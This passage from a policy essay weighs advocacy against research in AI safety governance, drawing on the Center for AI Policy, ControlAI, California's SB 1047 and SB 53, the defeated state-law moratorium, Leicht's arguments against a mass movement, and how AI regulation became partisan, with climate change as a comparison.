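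Green-Lowe argues that more people in AI policy should work on advocacy than on research, because advocacy is the central job and research helps only by making advocates more effective. Green-Lowe compares this to building houses. If a builder has two workers and a year to put up as many houses as possible, it would be foolish to make one of them a full-time surveyor. With a thousand workers it would make sense, because the surveyor's plans would help everyone. Segerie would like to see equal numbers of advocates and researchers, or even three advocates for each researcher.

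Where the next hire would do most good depends on what one more person would add, which a ratio alone cannot show. Suppose the field's achievement is the number of advocates multiplied by the average value of the policies they promote. With 56 advocates, one more adds about 1.8 per cent. Another researcher would do more good only by raising the average value by more than 1.8 per cent, which is a lot to expect from the 203rd researcher. So far, this model supports Green-Lowe's argument.

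This no longer holds if people are unsure whether the policies are good. In the earlier example of a rule with a 55 per cent chance of doing good, a study that was right 70 per cent of the time raised the rule's average value from 0.10 to 0.25 units. That study is worth as much as 84 extra advocates, but it would be worth nothing if everyone already knew that the rule was good. The disagreement over staffing therefore depends on the earlier one about how much people know, on whether each new advocate achieves as much as the last, and on whether a good researcher would make a good lobbyist.

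The type of research also matters. Green-Lowe ranks work by how close it is to the decisions that change companies' incentives. Legislators and regulators make those decisions, advocates try to persuade them, and other people draft the bills that advocates promote. Commentary on proposals is further away, and general theory is furthest. Green-Lowe would put perhaps 10 or 20 per cent of the field into drafting and similar support, and thinks most of the field's research is too abstract to help anyone lobby. An institute could act on this advice without lobbying, for instance by working out what an outside test of an AI model should involve.

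Some funders have come to accept part of this argument. Segerie notes that Asya Bergal, now at Coefficient Giving, has argued that many people about to join research organisations would do more good by building up the field, for example by training newcomers. Segerie would say the same of advocacy.

### The record of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP is the most direct test of Green-Lowe's advice, since it did little besides direct advocacy. Green-Lowe reports that in just under two years, with an average of about six full-time staff, it held 406 meetings with congressional offices and ran 20 events. Many of the congressional staff it met had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. These figures show that CAIP worked hard and that Congress was willing to listen, but not that anybody acted differently afterwards.

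There is some evidence that CAIP's advocacy influenced a few policymakers. Three congressional offices accepted its changes to bills they were writing, such as giving a safety office more power or protecting its officials' financial independence. Tom Kean Jr., a congressman whom CAIP had endorsed, wrote to the heads of AI companies about their security promises, in language similar to CAIP's questionnaire for candidates. CAIP could endorse candidates because it was a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. CAIP was also the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA.

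None of the three bills that CAIP edited became law, which Green-Lowe blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. Green-Lowe will not name the congressional offices involved because doing so would breach Washington etiquette, so outsiders cannot compare the drafts. CAIP's work apparently made no difference to federal law, but it probably improved the drafts, if Green-Lowe's account is right. CAIP hoped that most of the value of its work would come later, if a crisis led legislators to look for a bill and for people they trusted to explain it.

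The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) did not last long enough to find out. It needed about $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left in May 2025. Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others had declined to fund it. Some told Green-Lowe they had better options, some no longer thought politics was an effective route to AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money. None offered a specific criticism. In June, CAIP stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff, keeping a small reserve for the confidential review of important federal bills.

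In a later comment, Green-Lowe said that funders had relied far too heavily on one person's loss of interest in the organisation. But CAIP had also hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lost two members of its founding team early on. One reader advised small donors to be wary when every large funder has said no, because funders often know things they will not say in public. The closure is therefore poor evidence about whether lobbying Congress works, but it shows how fragile a strategy of waiting for the right moment can be. CAIP's main asset was its contacts in Congress, which lost much of their value when the staff left.

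### Campaigns in the British and Canadian parliaments

ControlAI, a campaign group, briefs legislators one at a time and asks them to sign a public statement about the dangers of AI. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, which put them at stage 4 or beyond in Green-Lowe's terms, but no law had followed. In its 2024 election manifesto, before ControlAI began collecting these signatures, the Labour Party had already promised binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models. ControlAI can therefore take credit for many of the signatures but not for that promise, and at the end of 2025 the Labour government had not introduced a bill to fulfil it.

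In Canada, ControlAI employee Samuel Buteau brought together members of parliament from several parties who signed a similar statement. According to Segerie, this set off a series of parliamentary hearings on the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If so, one person achieved a great deal quickly. Canadian politicians might have held some hearings on AI anyway, since two of the best-known scientists who warn about it, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, live in Canada, but they would have been less likely to choose superintelligence as the subject so soon. Hearings can inform legislators but do not commit them to anything.

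The British parliamentary group for future generations is the only one of these cases with a cost estimate. All-party groups have no formal powers and work through their members' questions, speeches and amendments. Hilton estimated that the group achieved one policy change for every £35,000, which looks cheap. But the cost of each change the group actually caused depends on how many would have happened without it. If half would have, the cost is £70,000. If nine in ten would have, it is £350,000, which might still be good value for an important change but would be poor value for a minor one. Hilton knew the cases well, but the estimate is a self-assessment, which is rarely the most reliable measure of influence.

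### California's two AI safety bills

The clearest example of advocacy that ended in a law comes from California, though it was not the law the advocates had asked for. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. In California, outside groups that help write and promote a bill are called its sponsors. One sponsor of SB 1047 was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the sister organisation of a research nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety.

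California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August. Green-Lowe gives some of the credit to Hollywood actors who feared that AI would replace them. Members of the state's congressional delegation pressured Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill in September. Newsom objected that its thresholds, based on cost and computing power, singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

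Newsom also asked a group of experts to study how the state should regulate such models. Their report, published in June 2025, favoured making companies more open about safety, requiring them to report incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Wiener used many of these ideas in a new bill, SB 53, whose sponsors included Encode, a youth-led group that had also sponsored SB 1047. Newsom signed it in September 2025, after the US Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to undergo the outside audits that SB 1047 would have required.

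It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the advocates. Newsom announced the expert study when he vetoed SB 1047, so without that bill there would probably have been no report in June 2025 and no SB 53 in its final form. That is a stronger causal link than any CAIP or ControlAI can point to. But a modest transparency bill might have passed in 2024 if the advocates had started with one.

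The policy analyst Anton Leicht warned that a defeat in California might persuade legislators elsewhere that the case for AI safety laws was weak. Green-Lowe answered that advocates who talked about catastrophe for years without proposing a bill would look insincere. So far, events fit Green-Lowe's view better. New York's legislature passed its own bill on the most advanced models, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, less than a year after the California veto.

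SB 53 also suggests that a field need not choose between research and advocacy. Advocates brought the subject to the governor, and experts without a bill to defend then worked out what he might accept. Segerie draws a different lesson, crediting much of the progress in America to individual legislators who cared a great deal, such as Wiener and Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. An advocate may achieve more by finding one such legislator than by collecting fifty signatures, but it may then be hard to tell whether the advocate changed the legislator's mind or found someone who already agreed.

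### What political scientists have found

Advocates remember their victories, so studies that chose cases regardless of who won are useful evidence. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington. After about four years, policy had not changed on roughly three in five. The side defending existing policy usually won, and more money was only weakly related to success. When policy did change, it tended to change substantially.

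By this standard, two years without a new federal law was a normal result for CAIP. The weak effect of money is also less encouraging for small groups than it sounds, because wealthy interests may have shaped the existing policy years earlier and then need only defend it. This describes AI in 2025 quite well, since federal law hardly restricted AI developers, so the companies won whenever Congress did nothing. But the finding that change comes rarely and in large steps gives some support to Green-Lowe's plan to have a bill ready.

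Experiments provide clearer evidence, but on narrower questions. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment conducted with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the group revealed that the attendees were donors. A research charity cannot use donations to gain access, but CAIP's 406 meetings show that there are other ways to get it.

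Getting a meeting is easier than changing a vote. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports an experiment in which constituents phoned randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised support for the bill by about 12 percentage points. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2024) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures, which found no effect from lobbying. All of these experiments concerned state politics and mostly familiar subjects. A legislator who has never thought about AI catastrophe might be easier to influence than one with settled views on schools, or might find the subject strange.

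Segerie draws on Broockman and Kalla's research on deep canvassing, in which a canvasser has a long, sympathetic conversation with an ordinary voter on the doorstep. In the result Segerie cites, a ten-minute conversation shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the exact middle of the range of opinion past only about three in every hundred others. Segerie reasons that if the best method known does so little, one half-hour meeting with a minister's busy chief of staff will do almost nothing, and policymakers need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. Segerie therefore argues that funders should stop rejecting projects because another group already does something similar.

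This experiment does not show that policymakers need to hear an argument repeatedly, though they may well. One conversation had a small effect, and nine more could bring the total to ten times that or add nothing. A minister's adviser also differs from a voter at the door, because the adviser's job is to take in arguments and pass them on.

The message advocates repeat also matters. A professional policy advocate, replying to Segerie, described a randomised trial by the research group Social Change Lab with about 3,500 participants. It tested which of eleven possible harms from AI made people most willing to act, and extinction made them least willing. Reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. Segerie wants policymakers to hear about the worst dangers by name, but the trial suggests that naming them first may be a mistake, at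 least with the public.

### Who should do the advocating

The same commenter doubted that Segerie should concentrate on what policymakers believe. The commenter argued that American politicians want votes and money, and that the AI industry will always have more money, so advocates need the public on their side. When another reader argued that public pressure would force policymakers to engage with the problem, Segerie replied that polls had long shown majority support for regulating AI in the United States without much result. CeSIA had helped bring about a French video on superintelligence that drew five million views, but its concrete successes came from in-person conversations. This is one organisation's experience, in a country where officials may feel less pressure from voters than members of Congress do.

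A reader of Green-Lowe's essay pointed out that many people think solving the technical problem of making AI safe is more promising than trying to out-lobby an industry raising hundreds of billions of dollars, since companies would gladly adopt a cheap solution. The reader found neither side's argument conclusive and thought that funders should pay for both kinds of work. Green-Lowe replied that the proposal was only to move people out of AI governance research and did not object to technical research, and the reader agreed. The proposal therefore does not ask an institute that tests models for dangerous abilities to stop, because that is technical work.

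Some research organisations have moved into advocacy anyway. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to public outreach after many years of technical research, and *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* cites this change in arguing that others should do more outreach too. An organisation that no longer expects its research to succeed in time risks little by switching, but an evaluator whose results are used by legislators on both sides risks more.

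Segerie takes this worry seriously. CeSIA gets into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because people see it as serious, and groups that only advocate can get only so far in international institutions. Segerie answers that established policy fields have both insiders and outsiders, so the risk affects who should advocate and how, not how much advocacy the field needs. If that is right, an institute could accept nearly everything Green-Lowe and Segerie say about the shortage of advocates and still decline to endorse the senator's bill, provided somebody else was ready to fight for it.

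## The case for selective engagement by experts

A research organisation can also advocate only on the part of a question it understands. The institute could tell the senator that outside testers need access to a model before its release, and press for a clause that guarantees that access, without endorsing the whole bill or asking the public to call lawmakers. Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has made a detailed case for working this way. He wants experts to keep using their contacts in government and to find allies among groups with narrow interests, but to avoid any attempt to build a mass movement for AI safety.

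### Leicht's case against a movement

By September 2025 several people were trying to build such a movement. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most advanced models, was making national headlines in Britain, and the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to publish a book for the general public. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht predicted that these efforts would probably do more harm than good.

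The argument starts from how quickly useful AI policy changes. An advocate might once have asked for a pause at the level of GPT-4, or for rules on any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. By 2025 Leicht thought a movement built on either request would be stuck with an unworkable demand, because the right policy depends on changing conditions, such as how good Chinese models are. Specialists can drop a request when the facts change, but members of a movement joined to win something specific and may see a new aim as a betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is falling. Experts get stuck too, though. The EU's AI Act uses the same 10^25 threshold, although the European Commission can amend it.

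Leicht also expects more popular causes to take over the movement. To grow large, it would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and they would soon outnumber those who worry about losing control of AI. Politicians could then satisfy most members with a law that does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Organised support may also look manufactured. A politician who gets calls from 5,000 people cares less about their votes than about the much larger number who might agree with them. If AI safety donors arranged the calls, the calls are poor evidence of what anyone else thinks. According to Leicht, senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching where AI safety money went and dismissing advice they could link to the main funders. Few people know the field well, so most would judge its experts by its most visible protesters.

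As an alternative, Leicht recommends groups that speak for one constituency on one issue, such as artists on copyright. His model is Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53 and has also worked on laws against sexual images of children. He thinks these groups' mistakes would do less damage to AI safety organisations because nobody would identify the groups mainly with AI safety. This fits badly with his worry about manufactured support. An official who learned that AI safety donors were funding an artists' group would have more reason to feel deceived than one who got a call from PauseAI, whose aim is in its name. The advice works only if the group really cares about its own issue and says who funds it.

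### How the moratorium on state AI laws failed

Leicht's main example is a proposed ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, part of a budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. The moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). On 1 July the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1. Leicht thinks senators acted because they believed the opposition was genuine. If AI safety groups had spent the previous months building a movement on the populist right, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the people who called senators as paid activists.

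The public disliked the moratorium clause. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reported a survey of 763 people who had voted in 2024, and *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (Common Sense Media, 2025) described a similar result three weeks earlier. Opponents of the moratorium commissioned both polls. The polls show what voters thought when asked, but not whether they put pressure on their senators.

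Much of the pressure came from organised groups. More than 100 consumer and children's groups called for the moratorium's removal, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Ted Cruz, the senator who led the push for the moratorium, had tied it to federal broadband grants to satisfy the Senate's budget rules, and campaigners warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of $42 billion in broadband money, not just of the $500 million meant for AI. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. The conservative activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's podcast to ask listeners to call their senators. In AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), he says he also texted President Trump to advise him to stay neutral.

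Two days before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, until then the moratorium's loudest Republican critic, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions. Groups quickly pointed to a loophole that they said would remove Tennessee's protections for children and artists. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. She withdrew from the deal the next day. Cruz blamed "outside interests", while Davis credited his own organisation and Bannon's show. Davis had reason to claim credit and Cruz had reason to blame outsiders, but the timing supports both accounts.

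The final count makes the result look more certain than it was. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* quotes the technology policy analyst Neil Chilson, who says that the contest was very close, and that Republican leaders arranged a near-unanimous vote to reunite the party after the deal collapsed. That night a reporter had counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium, and Cruz could not lose a fourth without support from a Democrat. Persuading one senator to switch could therefore have decided the outcome.

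So the public's opposition was real, and organised advocates made it effective. Their organising did not discredit it, because governors, broadcasters and children's charities had their own followings and ordinary reasons to object. Leicht may still be right that senators would have ignored the same calls from a group set up by AI safety donors. PauseAI campaigned against the moratorium, but Leicht notes that its contribution was tiny beside Bannon's, so the episode cannot settle whether he is. When supporters tried again in late 2025, the coalition that defeated them openly included AI safety advocates, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. Their presence evidently did not ruin the coalition's credibility.

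### Pulling policy sideways

Experts who avoid mass campaigns still have to choose which questions to work on. In *Policy Tug-O-War*, a 2007 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson pictured politics as a few ropes with a crowd pulling at each end. Each rope is a familiar dispute, such as whether taxes should be higher or lower. Policy could change in thousands of ways, but people take sides on only a few. Hanson cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension explains 85 per cent of the variation in votes in the US Congress.

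Hanson compares policy disputes to a tug-of-war. One more person on either side hardly changes the result, and has little reason to think that their own side is right. He therefore advises anyone who wants better policy to pull the rope sideways, by working on questions the two sides are not fighting over. On tax, this means leaving alone both the total and the share the rich pay, and instead asking what the government should tax. Few people will resist, and since few have thought about the question, a careful newcomer has a better chance of finding an improvement.

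Republicans and Democrats already fight over whether AI needs more regulation. They ignore the question of whether a developer should choose its own tester, on which the institute has useful knowledge. But a question that the parties ignore may matter a great deal to a company, so the institute may still meet plenty of resistance from the firm that would have to pay.

Hanson admits that sideways proposals have trouble attracting support or attention, and that both sides may suspect the person making them of disloyalty. A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested joining one side instead, helping with its usual fights and using the trust this earns to promote a neglected idea. That might suit a lobbyist, but a research organisation would lose access to the other party.

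In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recommends looking for proposals that both reduce AI risk and "genuinely" serve an aim the government already has. For example, a government that wants economic growth might support using AI to develop vaccines, which would also help against pathogens designed with AI. Preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks on power or water systems is worthwhile whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction from AI.

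Whittlestone rules out presenting a safety policy as something else. One check is whether the proposal would still be worth the government's money if the risk of an AI catastrophe were zero. If it wouldn't, the official needs to hear about that risk before deciding.

### Pressure from outside

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, argued in 2023 that AI safety had many people working within companies and governments and hardly anyone pressing from outside. Elmore had worked in animal advocacy, where the two approaches support each other. The Humane League campaigns against the meat producer Tyson Foods, while the Good Food Institute welcomes Tyson's investment in alternatives to meat. Elmore thinks companies are more willing to make voluntary promises when the alternative is a more hostile campaign. Public anger could help evaluators in the same way. An evaluator that depends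 on a developer for access has to worry about losing it, but a developer under enough pressure might ask for an evaluation.

Elmore responds to Leicht's point about changing requests by arguing that campaigners should say what the public wants and why, and leave the details to legislators and specialists. A call to pause AI is simple and, in Elmore's view, hard to misinterpret in a harmful way.

Political scientists call the influence of radical groups on moderate ones the radical flank effect. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that radicals can help everyone by making an issue prominent, or bring the whole movement down, especially if they turn violent. Social Change Lab studied Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021. The public disliked the tactic and the group said it had failed, but the researchers credit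 it with greatly increasing attention to home insulation, an issue on which more moderate groups then won policy changes. This is encouraging for Elmore, but British gas prices also rose sharply that autumn, which gave people another reason to think about insulation.

Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates as long as the public sees the two as distinct and cannot link them. He doubts that AI safety groups with the same funders and friends could manage this. In spring 2026 the suspect in a violent attack turned out to have posted on PauseAI's public Discord server, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally, but the posts are the kind of link Leicht had in mind.

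That March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, gave two further reasons why radicals would not help in this case. First, moderates have to want a milder version of the same policy, but moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the whole idea within hours. Second, the milder version has to be worth having. A smaller carbon tax still cuts emissions, but Leicht thinks an American pause without a treaty would just move AI development to countries with less democratic control.

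The bill also counts against Elmore's claim that a pause is hard to misinterpret. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* notes that the bill never defines "safe" and does not discuss how to reach a treaty, and calls safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, which disputes much of Leicht's essay, says he treats a pause as drawing again from the same set of possible futures, and therefore as a bad bet, because the one we are in is better than average. This reasoning fails if a pause would improve the odds, as its supporters intend.

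It is also unclear how easily public concern turns into pressure. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in which political messages about AI's economic effects changed people's policy preferences but made them less likely to take political action. Messages about safety might have different effects.

### What insiders leave unsaid

Critics of the expert approach say that insiders keep quiet about the dangers that worry them most to stay respectable. They are partly right. The ten groups whose joint submission named no specific risk did this, and almost nobody mentioned catastrophe during the moratorium fight. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* defends that silence because people trying to stop a bad bill can use any sound objection, including ones that matter more to others. Those trying to pass a good bill should give their real reasons. One reader concluded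 the opposite, that advocates should gather whatever arguments and allies will get the bill through.

For a research organisation, the first view is safer. Legislators bargain over a bill according to what they think it is for. If they have heard only about fraud and child safety, they will give up tests for catastrophic risks first, and the experts who wanted those tests will have trouble explaining why they object. Silence about extinction may not be necessary, since ControlAI won over British parliamentarians while talking openly about it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues for a different opening with the public, but it cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and America, in which reading about existential risk did not make participants less concerned about immediate harms.

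Some also suspect that insiders depend too much on the industry. Williams (2026) makes this charge against effective altruism in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. METR refuses companies' money, but this only partly removes the dependence, because an evaluator needs access to the companies' models.

### When a government is not interested

Access to officials achieves little if they do not care about the subject. At the Paris AI summit in early 2025, Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." The Trump administration had already cancelled Biden's executive order, one of the insiders' main achievements, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act. But a mass movement would have faced the same governments, and US states were still passing AI laws.

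Whittlestone also advises experts to prepare proposals for when interest returns, and in America it soon did. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a new body in Washington, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI risks and asked the defence official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting. Incident reporting had been on Muehlhauser's list of policy ideas since 2023. This does not show that his list had any influence, but specialists had three years to work out the details.

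### How Leicht's view changed in 2026

*Seductive Salience* (Leicht, April 2026) divides AI policy by how much precision it needs. Some questions, such as what to do for people who lose their jobs, will become major political issues whatever experts do, so Leicht argues that experts should work out good proposals early and get them to the politicians likely to want them. Other policies do harm if legislators get the details slightly wrong. Leicht puts rules for the most advanced models in this group and would keep them out of public debate as long as possible so that experts, companies and officials can compromise.

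Leicht admits he is troubled by the objection that this is undemocratic. He answers that elected representatives may try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result. But voters cannot judge a compromise they never hear about, and quiet negotiations favour those already taking part, including the companies. He also warns companies that if they refuse all regulation, advocates will have good reason to turn to the public.

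Leicht's view of the moratorium coalition changed more. In mid-2026 two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, published a draft bill that would have turned the strongest state laws on advanced AI into federal law and, in return, overridden many other state AI laws. Prominent AI safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. In *The Flood*, Leicht, who liked the draft, blames this opposition partly on the alliance that had beaten the moratorium. Its members had not agreed on what to pass instead, and most would never give up state laws in exchange for rules about catastrophic risk. Narrow coalitions, which he had recommended the year before, can therefore also limit what experts can support, if the experts need the same allies for the next fight.

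Leicht now wants many AI safety organisations with different politics, competing with one another and sometimes opposing each other's bills. In 2025 he had urged funders to distance themselves from movement-building, but *The Flood* tells donors who believe in a pause to fund groups that call for one. He still prefers quiet expert work. His own plan from March 2026 starts with transparency rules, then builds a market for independent assessment of AI models, and adds narrow regulations once the assessors have identified what is going wrong. In mid-2026, a legislator who liked that plan but was willing to override state laws would have found few established AI safety groups ready to help, though an institute that had joined no coalition could have done so.

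## Whether advocacy makes an issue partisan

A research organisation that stays out of coalitions may still be drawn into party politics, because its subject can become partisan whatever the organisation does. Aird and Bergal both listed this among the risks of policy work. If votes on AI safety followed party lines, a federal law could usually pass only when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and the other party might repeal it a few years later. An institute deciding whether to endorse a bill needs to know how issues become partisan and how much endorsements like its own contribute.

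### Party cues

Most people have not studied how governments should regulate AI, but they can form an opinion from the positions of politicians they trust, which political scientists call party cues. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students either a generous or a strict welfare programme. Liberal students supported even the strict one if they read that Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported even the generous one if they read that Republicans did. The students denied that their party's position had influenced them. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found a similar effect in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). When they told Republicans that Donald Trump supported a policy, many moved towards it, whether it was conservative or liberal.

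An issue that mainly specialists discuss can go for years without dividing voters, then divide them once party leaders take sides. People may also turn against a proposal because the other party's leaders want it. A scientist or a journal can have the same effect if the public links them with a party, as many people did with *Nature* after it endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. A research organisation could help make its own subject partisan in this way.

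In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief each held on economic policy. Some first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. The conversation persuaded them 28 per cent less than it persuaded people who had read a neutral message, and they argued back more. A chatbot is not a research institute, but the result suggests that a partisan label makes a messenger less persuasive without making it useless.

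New issues start without party labels. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that early support for regulation was broad in both parties, even for fairly controversial kinds, partly because legislators had no party cues to follow. They name four things that could end this agreement: rival definitions of the problem, the choice of policy tool, which groups take part, and which part of government handles the issue.

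A research organisation has some influence over all four. For example, the institute that tests AI models could propose a new regulator, which many Republicans would dislike on principle, or a testing standard that insurers and courts could use. The same research might support both proposals, but the opposition to them might be very different.

### What happened with climate change

People usually cite climate change as a warning, because it began with support from both parties and became one of the most partisan subjects in American politics. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised action in that year's presidential campaign and signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992. Scientists spent the next few years testifying, giving interviews and writing reports for the IPCC.

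Voters did not divide during this time. In *A Widening Gap* (2008), the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright used Gallup polls to compare the parties. In 1997 about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two fifths of Republicans did. If public engagement by scientists were enough to make an issue partisan, the gap should have opened well before 1997.

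Party leaders became much more prominent in the global warming debate in autumn 1997, when President Clinton and Vice President Gore campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, an agreement to cut emissions. For *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate About Global Warming on American Public Opinion* (2000), Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed the public before and after the campaign. Opinion as a whole hardly moved, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's view and strong Republicans away from it.

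Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula's *Party Cues in the News* (2021) traced the later split. It found that Democratic politicians featured in climate coverage more often than Republican ones, and that Republican voters became more sceptical in response to the Democrats' messages. This should worry advocates, because it means a party can polarise an issue by supporting it, even before the other side's leaders say much against it. Gore's 2006 film reached a huge audience, but Republican viewers knew him as a former Democratic candidate for president as well as the world's best-known climate campaigner.

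Industry also helped to divide the parties. In *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization About Climate Change* (2016), the sociologist Justin Farrell analysed two decades of writing by organisations that opposed action on climate change, and found that those with corporate funding were more likely to have produced polarising material. Americans for Prosperity, a group founded by the businessmen Charles and David Koch, persuaded hundreds of Republican politicians to sign a pledge against climate taxes. Advocacy therefore helped to make climate change partisan, but much of that advocacy came from people who wanted to prevent regulation.

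Researchers themselves probably had too little influence on public opinion to divide it. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 for *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012). They found that public concern depended mainly on what politicians did and on the economy, while publishing scientific information had a minimal effect. This may somewhat reassure a research organisation that fears causing a partisan split, but it also suggests that publishing will do little to persuade the public.

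Quiet expert work did not keep the parties together either. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions. The bill drew heavily on a plan that environmental groups and large companies had negotiated. Only eight Republicans voted for it, and the Senate never passed it. Negotiating a plan in this way resembles the approach Leicht recommends for rules on the most advanced AI models, but it did not protect the bill once party leaders had taken sides.

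### AI before the 2025 repeal

The AI safety field first became heavily involved in an American election in 2022, when Carrick Flynn ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Oregon. Flynn had worked on AI governance at research centres in Oxford and Washington, and he campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. A group funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, spent more than $10 million to support him. Rival candidates attacked the outside money, and Flynn got about half as many votes as the winner, Andrea Salinas.

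Moss was probably right that the race had not made longtermism partisan, because both Flynn and the people who attacked him were Democrats. But the race left a public record linking effective altruism to the billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's spending on one party. An executive at his company had given more than $20 million to Republicans, but this did little to offset the impression of one-party support. Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction in 2023 made the link more damaging.

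In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a fellowship programme, run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics in the article worried that the fellows would shift attention from harms AI was already causing to distant catastrophes, which would suit the leading AI companies. The critics did not accuse the fellows of favouring Democrats, but a reader who already distrusted experts could easily conclude that a small network was writing policy out of public view.

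President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of that month. It required companies training the most powerful models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. It also covered civil rights, workers and many other subjects. Politico reported in December that the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation, had helped to draft the order and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, saying that it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

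Republicans were less keen than Democrats on AI regulation before the order existed, so experts working with one party may not have made the subject partisan, though it looks that way. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. Republicans supported regulation less in both years, although they and Democrats had fairly similar views of AI's likely effects. The gap in support showed some signs of narrowing, and by 2023 most of the Republicans surveyed favoured government regulation.

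Republicans also objected less to the contents of Biden's order than its repeal suggests. Green-Lowe found in 2025 that Republican congressional staff were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks from AI and were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position. The administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute but kept it, and its AI plan that July called for more work on evaluating models and understanding how they work.

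Even so, politicians gradually took sides. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found that by 2026 views in Congress largely followed party lines, with Democrats mostly wanting more safeguards and Republicans mostly wanting fewer rules. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* attributes much of this to Trump, arguing that his actions against state regulation made clear where each faction stood. If so, a party leader provided the cue, as Clinton and Gore had done on climate.

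### The September 2026 attacks

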